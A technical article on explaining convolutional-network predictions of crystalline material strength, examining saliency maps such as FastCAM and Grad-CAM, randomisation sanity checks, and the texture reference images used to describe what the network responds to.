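# Explaining convolutional network predictions with saliency maps and example images that people can describe

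## The prediction to be explained and why a heatmap is not enough

Saliency maps and example images are two common ways of explaining what a neural network responds to in a picture. A saliency map is a heatmap that scores each location in the picture by its supposed importance to the network. An example image is another picture that the network responds to in much the same way. Palmer, Mundhenk and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the US combined the two in *Explaining neural network predictions of material strength* (2021). Their network predicts the strength of a crystalline material from electron microscope pictures. These pictures look abstract to people, so the group searched for familiar textures (dots, grids, braids) that draw a similar response from the network.

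### Networks, saliency maps, exemplars and concepts

A convolutional network, or CNN, is a neural network that applies small learned filters at every position of an image. A filter is a grid of numbers. At each position, the network multiplies those numbers by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products, which gives a large output where the image matches the filter's pattern. The outputs of one layer of filters form the input to the next layer. Early filters tend to respond to edges and fine grain, and later ones to larger arrangements. A final stage turns the last outputs into an answer, such as a category ("dog") or a single number for a material's strength. Training gradually adjusts the filters until the network's answers on a set of labelled images come close to the labels.

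*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes each layer's output as a cube of numbers. Two axes give the position in the image, and the third runs through the filters. The outputs of all the filters at one position form an activation vector. For example, the CNN that Hage, Seif and colleagues (2026) built for images of rigid foam in *Predicting Mechanical Properties of Lignin-Containing Polyurethane Rigid Foams from Microstructure* has 60 by 80 positions and 256 filters in its third layer, which gives 4,800 activation vectors of 256 numbers each. If patches from two images have nearly the same activation vector, the later layers receive nearly the same input from both, however different the patches look to a person.

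There are many ways to compute a saliency map. Some methods trace the network's output back to the input pixels, while others use the activations in intermediate layers. Braham, Ruddock and Hardin (2025), in *Generating and leveraging explanations of AI/ML models in materials and manufacturing research*, note that materials researchers often check a defect detector by seeing whether the map highlights the flaw that the network reported.

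An exemplar is a real image that shows a person what the network responds to. A concept is a property that people can name, such as "dotted" or "striped", and that a researcher can look for in the activations. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) treats heatmaps, exemplars and concepts as separate forms of explanation. It warns that any explanation produced after training may not match what the network computed, because a separate procedure generates it.

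### When a highlighted patch means something to the viewer

Suppose a network labels a photograph "dog" and the saliency map highlights the ears and eyes. Palmer and colleagues use this case as an example of a heatmap that works. But the map shows only locations, so the viewer has to supply the words "ear" and "eye" and the knowledge that ears and eyes are a sensible basis for recognising a dog.

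The viewer can supply neither for a crystal micrograph. The map highlights a grey patch of jumbled faces and edges that looks much like the grey patches around it. The prediction might depend on the size of the crystals, pits in their surfaces, the gaps between them or something without a name. An engineer who wants a stronger material needs to know which, and can't tell from the location.

Colleagues at the same laboratory had made this objection a year earlier. *Explainable Deep Learning for Uncovering Actionable Scientific Insights for Materials Discovery* (Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) argues that a cat's head makes sense as a highlighted region, whereas the pixels in micrographs of the same material don't correspond to any concept in materials science. A shorter version, *Actionable Attribution Maps for Scientific Machine Learning* (Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020), adds that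 the researchers may not know the answer themselves. A bad heatmap for "cat" looks wrong because everyone already knows how to recognize a cat, but a bad heatmap for a material's strength could pass unnoticed because nobody has a comparable picture of what makes one powder press into a stronger solid than another.

Location alone is sometimes enough, though. Braham and colleagues describe a CNN that predicted the flow properties of a 3D-printing material from photographs of a printed C shape. The saliency maps concentrated on the two ends of the C, where the particular printer's pump is the main influence. The researchers cropped out the ends and retrained the network. They didn't need to name the visual pattern, because the end of a C is a meaningful place. A micrograph of loose crystals has no such places, because a frame slightly to the left would have been an equally good sample of the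 same powder.

The difficulty does not come from electron microscopy itself either. In *Low-Magnification SEM May Suffice*, Schmid, Astankow and colleagues (2026) trained a vision transformer on 8,493 micrographs of broken ceramic from hip and knee implants to sort the fractures by cause. A vision transformer differs in design from a CNN, but the heatmap method they used, Grad-CAM, is a standard one for CNNs. Three in-house experts then discussed the heatmaps for a new set of fractures. They could say whether the highlighted marks were the ones an analyst would rely on, because fracture specialists have names for those marks, such as the smooth "mirror" around the origin of a crack, the "hackle" lines that radiate from it, pores, and traces of machining. This is fairly weak evidence that the heatmaps are right, since the experts rated them jointly and could see both the predicted and the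 true cause. But they had a vocabulary for judging the heatmaps, and the crystal pictures have no such vocabulary.

The foam study falls somewhere in between. Hage and colleagues trained their CNN on 107 micrographs to predict density and three compression properties, and report that it explains 85 to 91% of the variance. Their heatmaps highlight cell walls and strut junctions, which they take as confirmation that the network is interpretable. People can name these features, and they plausibly carry the load. But a foam consists of little else, so a highlighted cell wall doesn't show whether the prediction depends on wall thickness, cell size or how the cells connect. Researchers are still working on this gap even for ordinary images. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) present their method as a response to the trouble many heatmap techniques have linking important pixels to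 meaningful concepts.

### Predicting strength from 30 lots

The prediction task comes from Gallagher, Rever and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Compressive Strength of Consolidated Molecular Solids*. They collected 69,894 micrographs, each about a quarter of a millimetre across, from 30 lots, or production runs, of the material. For each lot they compressed two samples, recorded the highest stress each one bore, and averaged the two figures. This average, called the lot's peak stress, is the label for every micrograph from that lot.

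There are only 30 distinct target values, with about 2,300 images per label on average. Liu and colleagues kept 59,690 of the images after discarding those with black margins and other faults. The set-up assumes that a quarter-millimetre tile contains enough information to indicate how the whole lot will behave, which they present as the materials scientists' hypothesis, not an established fact. The labels are mostly consistent. The two tests on a lot differ by 2% on average, with one large exception of 14% for lot R.

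With only 30 target values, it is easy to overestimate a CNN's accuracy. A CNN has millions of adjustable numbers, and if it can tell the lots apart by any consistent difference in appearance, it can return the right stress for each without having learned a general relation between structure and strength. Randomly dividing the images into training and test sets would not expose this, since every lot would appear in both. Neighbouring micrographs also overlap slightly at their edges, because the microscope recorded each sample as a mosaic.

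In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) randomly labelled 200 people "patient" or "healthy" and trained CNNs on slices from their brain scans. The networks scored up to 96% when slices from the same person were in both the training and the test set, but about 50%, or chance, when each person's slices were all in one set.

Gallagher and colleagues guarded against this with leave-one-lot-out testing. They set one lot aside, trained a fresh network on the other 29, and had it predict a peak stress for every image in the missing lot. The median of those predictions served as the prediction for the lot. They repeated this for all 30 lots and averaged the percentage errors:

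$$\text{error} = \frac{100\%}{30}\sum_{L=1}^{30}\frac{|\hat{y}_L - y_L|}{y_L}$$

Here $y_L$ is the measured peak stress of lot $L$, and $\hat{y}_L$ is the median prediction from a network trained without any images of that lot.

They compared three predictors. The first was DenseNet-121, a standard CNN that had already learned general visual features from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The second was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, using image features designed by people. The third always predicted the mean peak stress of 1,580 psi (pounds per square inch), regardless of the image.

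| Predictor | Mean percentage error | Root mean square error (psi) |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 10% | 206 |
| Random forest on hand-designed features | 13% | 271 |
| Always the mean | 26% | 419 |

The images clearly contain information about strength, and it carries over to lots that the network was not trained on. The deep network's lead over the random forest is less secure, because it rests on 30 test cases, and the random forest did better on six of them. Without the doubtful lot R, the errors are 9% and 11%. When Gallagher and colleagues trained on fewer lots, the random forest did better until about 20 lots were available. The deep network was still improving at 29 lots, which suggests that it had too few lots to learn from, regardless of how many pictures there were of each.

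The hand-designed features described either surface texture or local shapes such as corners and blobs. The random forest had an error of 13% with texture features alone and 19% with shape features alone, and adding shape to texture brought no real gain. This is a reason to try texture words first when explaining the CNN's predictions, although the CNN could rely on different features from the random forest.

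The other comparison was with human judgement. Two experts looked at about ten micrographs per lot and rated particle size, porosity, surface area and two other attributes. On the 17 lots that also had instrument measurements of the particles, a random forest with texture features had an error on average 24% lower than forests that used the ratings, the measurements or both. The comparison was uneven, because the experts saw about ten images per lot and the texture forest used about two thousand, but it suggests that the micrographs contain useful detail that the experts' list of attributes misses. A blurring experiment in the same study suggested that this detail is very fine. Gallagher and colleagues called the deep network a black box and left explaining it to future work.

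### What Palmer and colleagues changed

Palmer and colleagues reused the task, the 69,894 images and most of the training recipe. They replaced DenseNet with ResNet-50, another standard CNN design, because it gave "slightly better" predictions, though they give no error figure for it. They trained until the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) stopped falling, and kept the version of the network with the best score on a validation set of images that they had not used to adjust the filters.

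They do not say whether the validation images came from separate lots. They describe their approach as similar overall to the earlier one, so they may have held out whole lots. If the validation images came from the same lots as the training images, a network could score well by recognising the lot, as in the brain scans, and picking the best-scoring version would favour networks that do this. We therefore cannot assume that the 10% error of Gallagher and colleagues' DenseNet applies to the network being explained. Leave-one-lot-out testing also produces 30 slightly different networks, whereas Palmer and colleagues explain a single network and apply it to all 30 lots, including lots that supplied its training images. Liu and colleagues state that they trained their own network on all 30 lots.

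The introduction to the 2021 paper may confuse readers because it illustrates destructive testing with tensile strength, where a machine pulls a sample apart. The peak stresses in this dataset come from compression tests, where a machine squeezes the sample. A material can be strong in one test and weak in the other, so any physical explanation of the textures has to account for resistance to squeezing.

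### The procedure in outline

The method needs the trained CNN and a reference set, a labelled collection of easily described images separate from the training images. Palmer and colleagues used 5,640 pictures in 47 named texture classes. They run every micrograph and texture picture through the network, compute a saliency map for each, and keep the activation vector at the most salient location. The same filters produce all of these vectors, so micrographs and texture pictures are points in one feature space, and the distance between two points measures how differently the network responds to them. The texture pictures nearest to a micrograph, or nearest on average to all the micrographs of a lot, serve as exemplars. Averaging each lot's distances to the pictures in each texture class gives 47 numbers per lot. Palmer and colleagues then correlate closeness to each class with peak stress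 across the 30 lots. This texture correlation puts "dotted" near the strong end and "braided" near the weak end. Finally, a person compares the textures at both ends with the crystals and proposes a physical reason for the match, such as cracks or surface pits.

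## How the saliency map picks a location

Palmer and colleagues keep the activation vector from a single location in each layer they examine, so the saliency method determines which part of a micrograph the textures will describe. They used FastCAM, which their co-author Nathan Mundhenk had developed with Chen and Friedland (*Efficient Saliency Maps for Explainable AI*, 2019). Mundhenk, Chen and Friedland wanted a map that took little enough computation for robots, phones and very large satellite images. Many detailed saliency maps need a backward pass, which works back from the network's output to find how much a small change in each pixel would alter that output. The central part of FastCAM needs only the forward pass, the ordinary run that produces the prediction.

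### Scoring locations by their activity

ResNet-50 processes an image at five successively coarser scales. For an input of 224 by 224 pixels, the grids have 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7 positions on each side. FastCAM takes the activations at the end of each scale, after a step called ReLU has set all negative outputs to zero. At every position it then turns the activation vector into one score, the SMOE Scale:

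$$\varphi = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{r}\mu\,\log_2\left(\frac{\mu}{x_k}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the number of filters, $x_k$ is the output of filter $k$ at that position, and $\mu$ is the mean of the $r$ outputs.

A location scores high only if its filter outputs are both large and uneven. Suppose the outputs alternate between 1 and 2. Their mean is 1.5, and the two logarithms are 0.585 (for 1.5/1) and −0.415 (for 1.5/2). The logarithms average 0.085, and multiplying by the mean gives a score of 0.127. If the outputs alternate between 2 and 3, the mean is 2.5, the logarithms are 0.322 and −0.263, and the score is only 0.074. The second location is more active, but the difference of 1 between its outputs is smaller relative to the mean. The standard deviation is 0.5 in both cases, so it would rank the two locations equally. Outputs of 2 and 4 score 0.255, twice as much as 1 and 2, while identical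 outputs score zero however large they are.

Real activation vectors contain many zeros because of the ReLU step. The formula can't divide by zero, so Mundhenk and his co-authors add a millionth to every output. This gives filters that output 0 a lot of influence on the score. If half the filters output 0 and the other half 2, the score is about 9.5, more than 70 times the score when the halves output 1 and 2. This influence suits their aim of finding places where a few filters respond strongly and most do not.

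SMOE stands for Saliency Map Order Equivalence. The formula comes from a standard way of estimating the spread of a gamma distribution, a skewed distribution over positive numbers. The full estimate requires repeated calculation, and Mundhenk and colleagues removed the steps that change the scores but not their order. The texture procedure needs only the most salient location, which stays the same.

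The remaining steps merge the five maps into one. FastCAM first squashes each map to values between 0 and 1, by replacing every score with the share of a normal distribution that lies below it. The distribution has the map's own mean and standard deviation, so an average score becomes 0.5. FastCAM then enlarges each map to the size of the input image by interpolation and takes a weighted average:

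$$c_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} w_s\,m_{s,ij}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} w_s}$$

In this formula, $m_{s,ij}$ is the squashed and enlarged score from scale $s$ at pixel $(i,j)$, and $w_s$ is the weight of that scale. The best-performing weights were 0.18, 0.15, 0.37, 0.40 and 0.72, so the coarsest scale supplies about 40% of the result.

Enlarging a coarse map makes it look smooth but adds no detail. Palmer and colleagues feed in crops of 352 by 352 pixels, which gives a final grid of 11 by 11 cells, each about 20 micrometres across on the sample. They got their best results from this grid's activations. They don't say whether the grid's own map or the merged map determines the location, but in either case they choose one of 121 cells. A pit or crack smaller than a cell can affect the activation vector, but choosing a cell can't separate it from the rest of that cell.

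In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) tested saliency maps on brain scans with pituitary tumours. The tumours covered 1.4% of the image on average, slightly less than one cell of an 8 by 8 grid. When they used only that grid, the peak of their map fell inside the tumour in 7% of images. Adding a 30 by 30 grid raised this to 28%.

### Tying the map to the prediction

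The SMOE formula doesn't use the network's output. It measures how active the network is at a location, and a location can be very active without contributing much to the prediction. Two locations with the same set of activations get the same score, even if the active filters raise the predicted strength at one and have no effect on it at the other. The map would also stay the same if someone changed every prediction by replacing all the weights after the last scale.

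Grad-CAM supplies the missing connection. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from a chosen output $y$, such as the score for "dog", and compute its gradient: how much $y$ would change if filter $k$ responded slightly more strongly at position $(i,j)$. Averaging the gradient over all $Z$ positions gives each filter a weight, and the map is a weighted sum of the filters' responses $A^k$:

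$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\right)$$

A filter's weight is positive if the filter raises the "dog" score and negative if it lowers it. The maximum sets negative totals to zero, because the map is meant to show evidence for the chosen class. If a photograph contains a cat and a dog, the map for each class highlights that animal, whereas the SMOE Scale gives one map for both classes.

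Grad-CAM normally uses the last and coarsest grid, so Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied its map point by point with a more detailed one. Mundhenk and colleagues do the same with the SMOE map and Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that averages the gradients in a more elaborate way. To stand out in the combined map, a location needs both strong activity and a positive connection to the predicted class. They also multiplied the SMOE map by an inverted Grad-CAM++ map to make a "Non-Class" map, which shows what the network responded to but did not use for the class decision. The SMOE map alone includes both kinds of location.

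### What the retraining tests measured

To compare saliency maps, Mundhenk and his co-authors used two tests that Hooker and colleagues had developed. Remove-and-retrain blanks out the most salient pixels in every image, trains a new network on the damaged images and measures its accuracy. If the map is good, accuracy should fall sharply. Keep-and-retrain blanks out the least salient pixels instead, and accuracy should stay high. The combined score adds up the accuracies at several levels of masking and subtracts the "remove" total from the "keep" total. These are the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

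| Saliency map | Keep | Remove | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMOE Scale multiplied by Grad-CAM++ | 3.66 | 2.22 | 1.44 |
| Gradient, averaged over noisy copies of the image | 3.52 | 2.12 | 1.41 |
| Grad-CAM++ alone | 3.64 | 2.27 | 1.37 |
| SMOE Scale alone | 3.61 | 2.31 | 1.30 |
| Plain gradient | 3.57 | 3.54 | 0.04 |

(The combined scores come from unrounded totals.)

The SMOE Scale does well for a statistic that doesn't use the output, but it scores below Grad-CAM++, and their product scores highest. The figure of 1.30 also depends on the weights, and it drops to 1.15 when all five scales are weighted equally. The better weights came from earlier tests of each scale, partly on ImageNet itself.

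The speed advantage is much clearer. Computing the SMOE map adds 0.3 to 1.0% to the computation of a forward pass, while a full backward pass adds at least 100%. The averaged gradient, the method closest to SMOE in the table, needs 15 backward passes. This speed was convenient for the crystal study but not necessary, since Palmer and colleagues processed all the texture pictures in under an hour and could have used a slower map.

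ImageNet suits a measure of activity because most of its photographs have a prominent object, the label names that object, and the network is usually most active there. A crystal micrograph has the same kind of texture from edge to edge. If that texture carries the information about strength, a network retrained on images with some patches missing could find it in the patches that remain, and that test would hardly separate a good map from a bad one. Tests of individual scales offer some encouraging evidence on texture. Mundhenk and colleagues compared nine easily computed statistics on object photographs, scenes and overhead pictures of cars. At the finest scale, the standard deviation did no better than a random map, perhaps because it tended to highlight whole areas of modest texture. The SMOE Scale avoided this failure.

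Retraining is also limited because it produces a different network from the one that needs explaining. If accuracy falls, the missing pixels held useful information, but the original network may have relied on something else. Masking pixels without retraining tests the original network directly, but the mask itself can disturb the prediction.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) measured that disturbance in a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They removed patches in order of salience and averaged the network's confidence along the way, so a lower score means a better map. When they painted the patches black, Grad-CAM scored 0.347, almost the same as the 0.355 for a random order. When they blocked the patches inside the transformer instead, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random order 0.512. The black patches had apparently disturbed the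 network's predictions wherever they were.

The same experiment gives some evidence of how much a map loses when it isn't tied to a particular output. The three researchers made a general version of Grad-CAM by averaging its maps over all the classes, ignoring whether each influence was positive or negative. This version scored 0.475, not far from random, so most of Grad-CAM's advantage came from being tied to a particular output. The evidence is limited because the network was a transformer with only 57% accuracy, and an averaged Grad-CAM map is not a SMOE map.

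### A map for a single number

FastCAM can mean either the SMOE map alone or its product with a Grad-CAM map. Mundhenk's summary of the laboratory's project, *Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as the combination. But Palmer and colleagues probably used the SMOE map alone. They report that "only a forward pass is required", whereas Grad-CAM also needs a backward pass through at least the last layers, and they mention merging scales but no gradient. If they did use the SMOE map alone, their "most salient" location is the one with the strongest and most uneven activity. That location may raise the predicted strength, lower it or barely affect it.

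They note that other saliency methods could take FastCAM's place, and a map of contributions to the predicted strength would be easy to make. A standard ResNet-50 ends by averaging each filter's response over the last grid and adding up the averages with fixed weights. If the strength network has this ending, the predicted peak stress is

$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_{i,j} c_{ij}, \qquad c_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}$$

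where $w_k$ is the final weight of filter $k$, $b$ is a constant and $Z$ is 121. Each cell's contribution $c_{ij}$ is then a definite amount of stress, and the contributions add up exactly to the prediction minus the constant. Selvaraju and colleagues show that Grad-CAM reduces to this kind of weighted sum in networks with such an ending. It doesn't even need a backward pass, because the weights are already stored in the network.

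This ending also removes a known fault of Grad-CAM. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues prove that averaging the gradient over positions loses information unless the gradient is the same at every position. That condition holds here because each filter has one weight for the whole grid.

Unlike ordinary Grad-CAM, a strength map would have to keep negative values. Setting them to zero makes sense for locating a dog in an image, but in a strength map it would remove the regions that lower the prediction, which are the ones an engineer looking for cracks wants to see.

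It would also need a point of comparison. All the lots have a substantial peak stress, so much of what the cells contribute is common to every micrograph, and the useful question is why the network predicts more or less than usual for this one. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same ambiguity in classifiers. "Why husky?" and "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" are different questions with different maps, and most existing tests cover only the first. For the crystals, one could subtract the average contribution of a cell across all lots and pick the cell with the largest remaining value, positive or negative.

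Even this map would be exact only for cells of the last grid. Each cell's activation vector depends on pixels well outside its own 32-pixel square, because every layer of filters combines neighbouring positions. The visible patch under the chosen cell is therefore only part of what produced its contribution.

### Tests that scramble the network

A simpler check is to test whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of those labels, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A map that looks the same in either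 test cannot explain what the network learned from its data.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation, which produces sharp, attractive maps by discarding negative gradients on the way back to the pixels, gave almost the same map even when the entire network was random. With some other methods, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The group found such maps strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no training. A viewer who expects the network to rely on the bird will find the bird's outline convincing.

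The product of Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation failed too, although Grad-CAM passed by itself. The combined version of FastCAM may have the same problem, because it also multiplies a map that depends on the output by one that may not. Multiplying by Grad-CAM++ partly connects the result to the prediction, but the fine detail can still come from the other map.

Randomising the weights after the last scale would not change the SMOE map, because the formula doesn't use them. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found the same weakness in Eigen-CAM, which builds its map from the main pattern of variation in the activations and also ignores the output. Its maps barely changed when they randomised the final part of the classifier. Eigen-CAM was also poor at finding objects. The share of its map inside a brain tumour was typically about half of what an even spread over the image would give, and on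 everyday photographs it did no better than chance. The SMOE Scale is a different statistic and did much better than chance on ImageNet, so these results show a risk in using activations alone rather than a measured failure of FastCAM.

Grad-CAM continues to do well on randomisation tests. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, the correlation between Grad-CAM's original maps and its new ones fell to 0.39 when the researchers randomised the classifier, and to between 0.15 and 0.18 when they also randomised the middle and early layers. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, still had a correlation of 0.75 after they randomised the classifier, so its maps depended less on what the classifier had learned. Yet SmoothGrad's peak fell on the diseased spots more often than Grad-CAM's.

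Researchers have become more cautious about what passing a randomisation test means. *Playing the network backward* (2026) confirms that Grad-CAM maps change when the whole CNN is randomised, but warns that this doesn't make them faithful to the network's reasoning. A map that changes completely could still have been wrong to begin with. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) reports near-perfect randomisation scores for Grad-CAM on three CNN designs and at every level of accuracy. It attributes these results to a flaw in how the scores handle noise in gradient methods, and concludes that the scores are unsuitable for judging Grad-CAM.

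A failed test is also open to question. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the comparison on images that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. The result depends on the images as well as the method, so we can infer little about crystal micrographs from a pass or failure on photographs of birds. That would require running the test on the strength network itself, which Palmer and colleagues do not report doing.

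### Heatmaps as evidence of a physical mechanism

Materials researchers still rely heavily on plausible heatmaps, as the foam study by Hage and colleagues shows. Their CNN has one branch for density and another for compression properties, and they computed Grad-CAM maps for each. Both sets of maps highlighted the walls and struts and left the empty pores dark. The density highlights clustered around thicker struts, while the compression highlights spread across connected networks of junctions. The group concluded that the network had learned meaningful relations between geometry and mechanical behaviour "rather than spurious image correlations".

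The maps differ between the density and strength branches, which counts in their favour, because a map that ignored the output would look the same for both. But nearly all the edges in a foam micrograph are in the walls and struts, and the pores are mostly blank, so an edge detector would also highlight the walls and struts and leave the pores dark. One would expect this overall pattern whether the network had learned the mechanics of foam or had learned to recognise each foam recipe by some detail of its walls.

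Hage and colleagues offer the network's accuracy as further support for their heatmaps, citing errors of mostly 1 to 5% on the foams shown in them. But accuracy doesn't show that the heatmaps are right, since the predictions would be just as good if the heatmaps were wrong. They also calculated overall accuracy on the whole dataset, including the 40% of images used for training. They report neither a randomisation test nor a removal test, though both would take little computation with 107 images. They could retrain the network on shuffled labels and check whether the heatmaps still highlight the struts, or blur the junctions and check whether the predicted strength changes more than when they blur an equal length of plain wall.

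## The reference images and the words attached to them

The saliency map picks out a patch of crystal, and the reference set supplies the words to describe it. Palmer and colleagues took their 47 texture classes from the Describable Textures Dataset, a public collection of photographs sorted by English adjectives such as "dotted", "braided" or "wrinkled". Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues (2013) introduced it in *Describing Textures in the Wild* as a benchmark for software that describes patterns in everyday words. They did not design it for explaining networks, a use that depends heavily on which pictures illustrate each word.

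### Building the texture collection

The vocabulary comes from psychological research by Bhushan, Rao and Lohse, who identified 98 English words for textures. Cimpoi and colleagues wanted words for how a texture looks, so they dropped words like "corrugated", which has more to do with the shape of a surface, and "messy", which doesn't correspond to a definite visual feature. They also merged near-synonyms, so that "coiled", "spiraled" and "corkscrewed" became one class. This left 47 words.

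They then searched Google and Flickr for these words and related terms, and downloaded about 100,000 images. Crowd workers, paid online for small tasks, removed images that had low resolution, a watermark or too much in them besides texture. Three workers then used a dictionary definition and examples of good and bad matches to vote on whether each remaining image matched its word. The researchers checked the 200 or so most popular images for each word by hand and kept 120.

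Many pictures need more than one word; marble, for example, can be veined, stratified and cracked at once. Asking five workers about every remaining word for every picture would have taken about 1.2 million answers, so the group asked only about words likely to occur together, roughly ten per picture. This method found all the applicable words for at least 75% of the pictures.

Palmer and colleagues describe the collection as 47 classes of 120 samples, so they apparently used only the main word for each picture. A photograph of cracked, stratified marble in the "stratified" class would then count only towards "stratified", even when a micrograph is close to it because of the cracks.

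The pictures within a class also vary widely, since "veined" covers both leaves and marble. In *Deep filter banks for texture recognition, description, and segmentation*, Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues (2015) later measured how closely the words are tied to materials. They applied the 47 words to 1,000 photographs of ten materials and calculated how much knowing either the word or the material reduces uncertainty about the other. The averages were 14% and 0.5%. They report 14% for guessing the material from a word, but the two figures must be swapped. Both divide the same shared information by the total uncertainty about whatever is being guessed, which is greater for ten equally common materials than for a word that either applies or doesn't. A single word therefore gives almost no information about the material, and an engineer can't tell from a match with "dotted" what the dots are.

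The variety of pictures within a class helps explain why a micrograph is close to them. If it is close to pictures of dotted cloth, wings and paper, the dots are the most likely reason, because the pictures have little else in common. This reasoning fails when the pictures in a class share something besides what the word describes.

### When the word and the pictures disagree

Wu, Timm and Maji (2020), in *Describing Textures using Natural Language*, asked five crowd workers to describe each picture in the collection in their own words. They dropped two classes, "freckled" and "potholed", because their pictures mostly showed human faces and road scenes and the descriptions contained few texture terms. A micrograph could be close to the "freckled" class because of the spots, but also because of the soft shading of skin or the line of an eyebrow.

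The strength study kept both classes. In its ranking of textures, which runs from −1 to 1, "flecked" scores 0.81 and "freckled" scores −0.88. Both words mean covered in small spots, but "flecked" is among the textures most associated with strong lots and "freckled" is among those most associated with weak lots. An engineer going by the words alone would conclude that small spots indicate both strength and weakness.

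The interpretation has to start from the pictures. The faces in the "freckled" pictures are an obvious possible cause, and replacing those pictures with close crops of freckled skin would be a simple check. If the class then moved towards the strong end, the faces were responsible. If it did not move, the network may distinguish two kinds of spot that have no separate names in English, for instance by their contrast or spacing.

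The score for "crystalline" is also easy to misread. It is −0.70, although every micrograph shows crystals. The score describes how the micrographs' closeness to a particular set of web photographs varies from lot to lot, and doesn't indicate whether the material is crystalline.

Other reference sets have doubtful labels too. De Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025) relabelled part of a widely used collection of bird photographs for the experiments in *On the Performance of Concept Probing* because the collection's labels for features such as beak shape and belly colour were unreliable.

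### Do convolutional networks rely on texture?

Palmer and colleagues chose textures because they suspected that the structure of the material determined which regions were salient. This choice limits the possible answers, because the nearest reference images will be textures whatever the network responds to. Even a network that relied on the outlines of individual crystals would be matched to textures.

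A well-known study gave reason to expect CNNs to rely on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and Michaelis (2018) tested networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. For a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture, a standard ResNet-50 ranked "Indian elephant" first, at 64%, with no cat among its top three answers. People mostly identified the objects by shape. The same network design learned to use shape when trained on pictures with misleading textures, so the preference for texture was not built into the design.

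Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that such pictures show which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict, not how much it relies on each cue in an ordinary photograph. The elephant skin also covered the background, so the picture gave the network more texture than shape to use. Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. For local shape, they used a 6 by 6 grid. To weaken texture, they smoothed away fine detail while largely preserving the edges. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained.

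| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |

On these figures, CNNs depend mainly on local shape. But shuffling 36 tiles may simply do more damage than smoothing. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put both kinds of damage on one scale:

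$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $J$ is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, calculated from hand-designed image features. An SDI of 0 means the categories are as easy to separate as before. At similar SDI values, all five CNNs lost more accuracy from blurring, which weakens texture, than from warping, which distorts shape. Burgert and colleagues found the opposite, but the common scale may not explain the difference, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced the shuffled tiles with a smooth distortion, and their blur weakened edges as well as texture.

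Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in the original test pictures. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their answers scored 0.73 for shape but 0.29 for texture. If people can't agree on what a texture shows, a network's answer is hard to interpret as a preference.

These findings all concern photographs of objects. The most relevant evidence for micrographs comes from a second experiment by Burgert and colleagues, who trained the same ResNet-50 design on pictures from different fields. Networks for everyday photographs depended most on local shape, those for medical images depended more on colour, and those for aerial and satellite images were the most sensitive to the loss of texture. Like a crystal micrograph, a satellite picture of farmland has a repeated pattern and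 no central object. Texture features had also outperformed shape features in the earlier strength study by Gallagher and colleagues. Textures were therefore a sensible first choice, but one could test whether the network relies on them by smoothing or shuffling the micrographs and measuring how much the predicted stress changes.

The distinction may matter less for crystals. Kim and colleagues define texture as a pattern that repeats consistently within patches of various sizes. A heap of similar crystals fits that definition, even if the network responds to the corners of each one.

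### The same network with a different reference set

A network's explanation can change completely when only the reference images change. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used three methods to explain one CNN that classifies scenes into 365 types. They applied each method with two labelled collections, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images).

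In the first, they fitted a simple formula that predicts the network's answer from the objects present in a picture. The second gives each filter the name of the object that best matches the areas where it responds strongly. These are some of the results:

| Item explained | Explanation from ADE20k | Explanation from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| "Hockey arena" answer | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
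| "Cornfield" answer | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Filter 239 | pool table | horse |
| Filter 384 | washer | bicycle |

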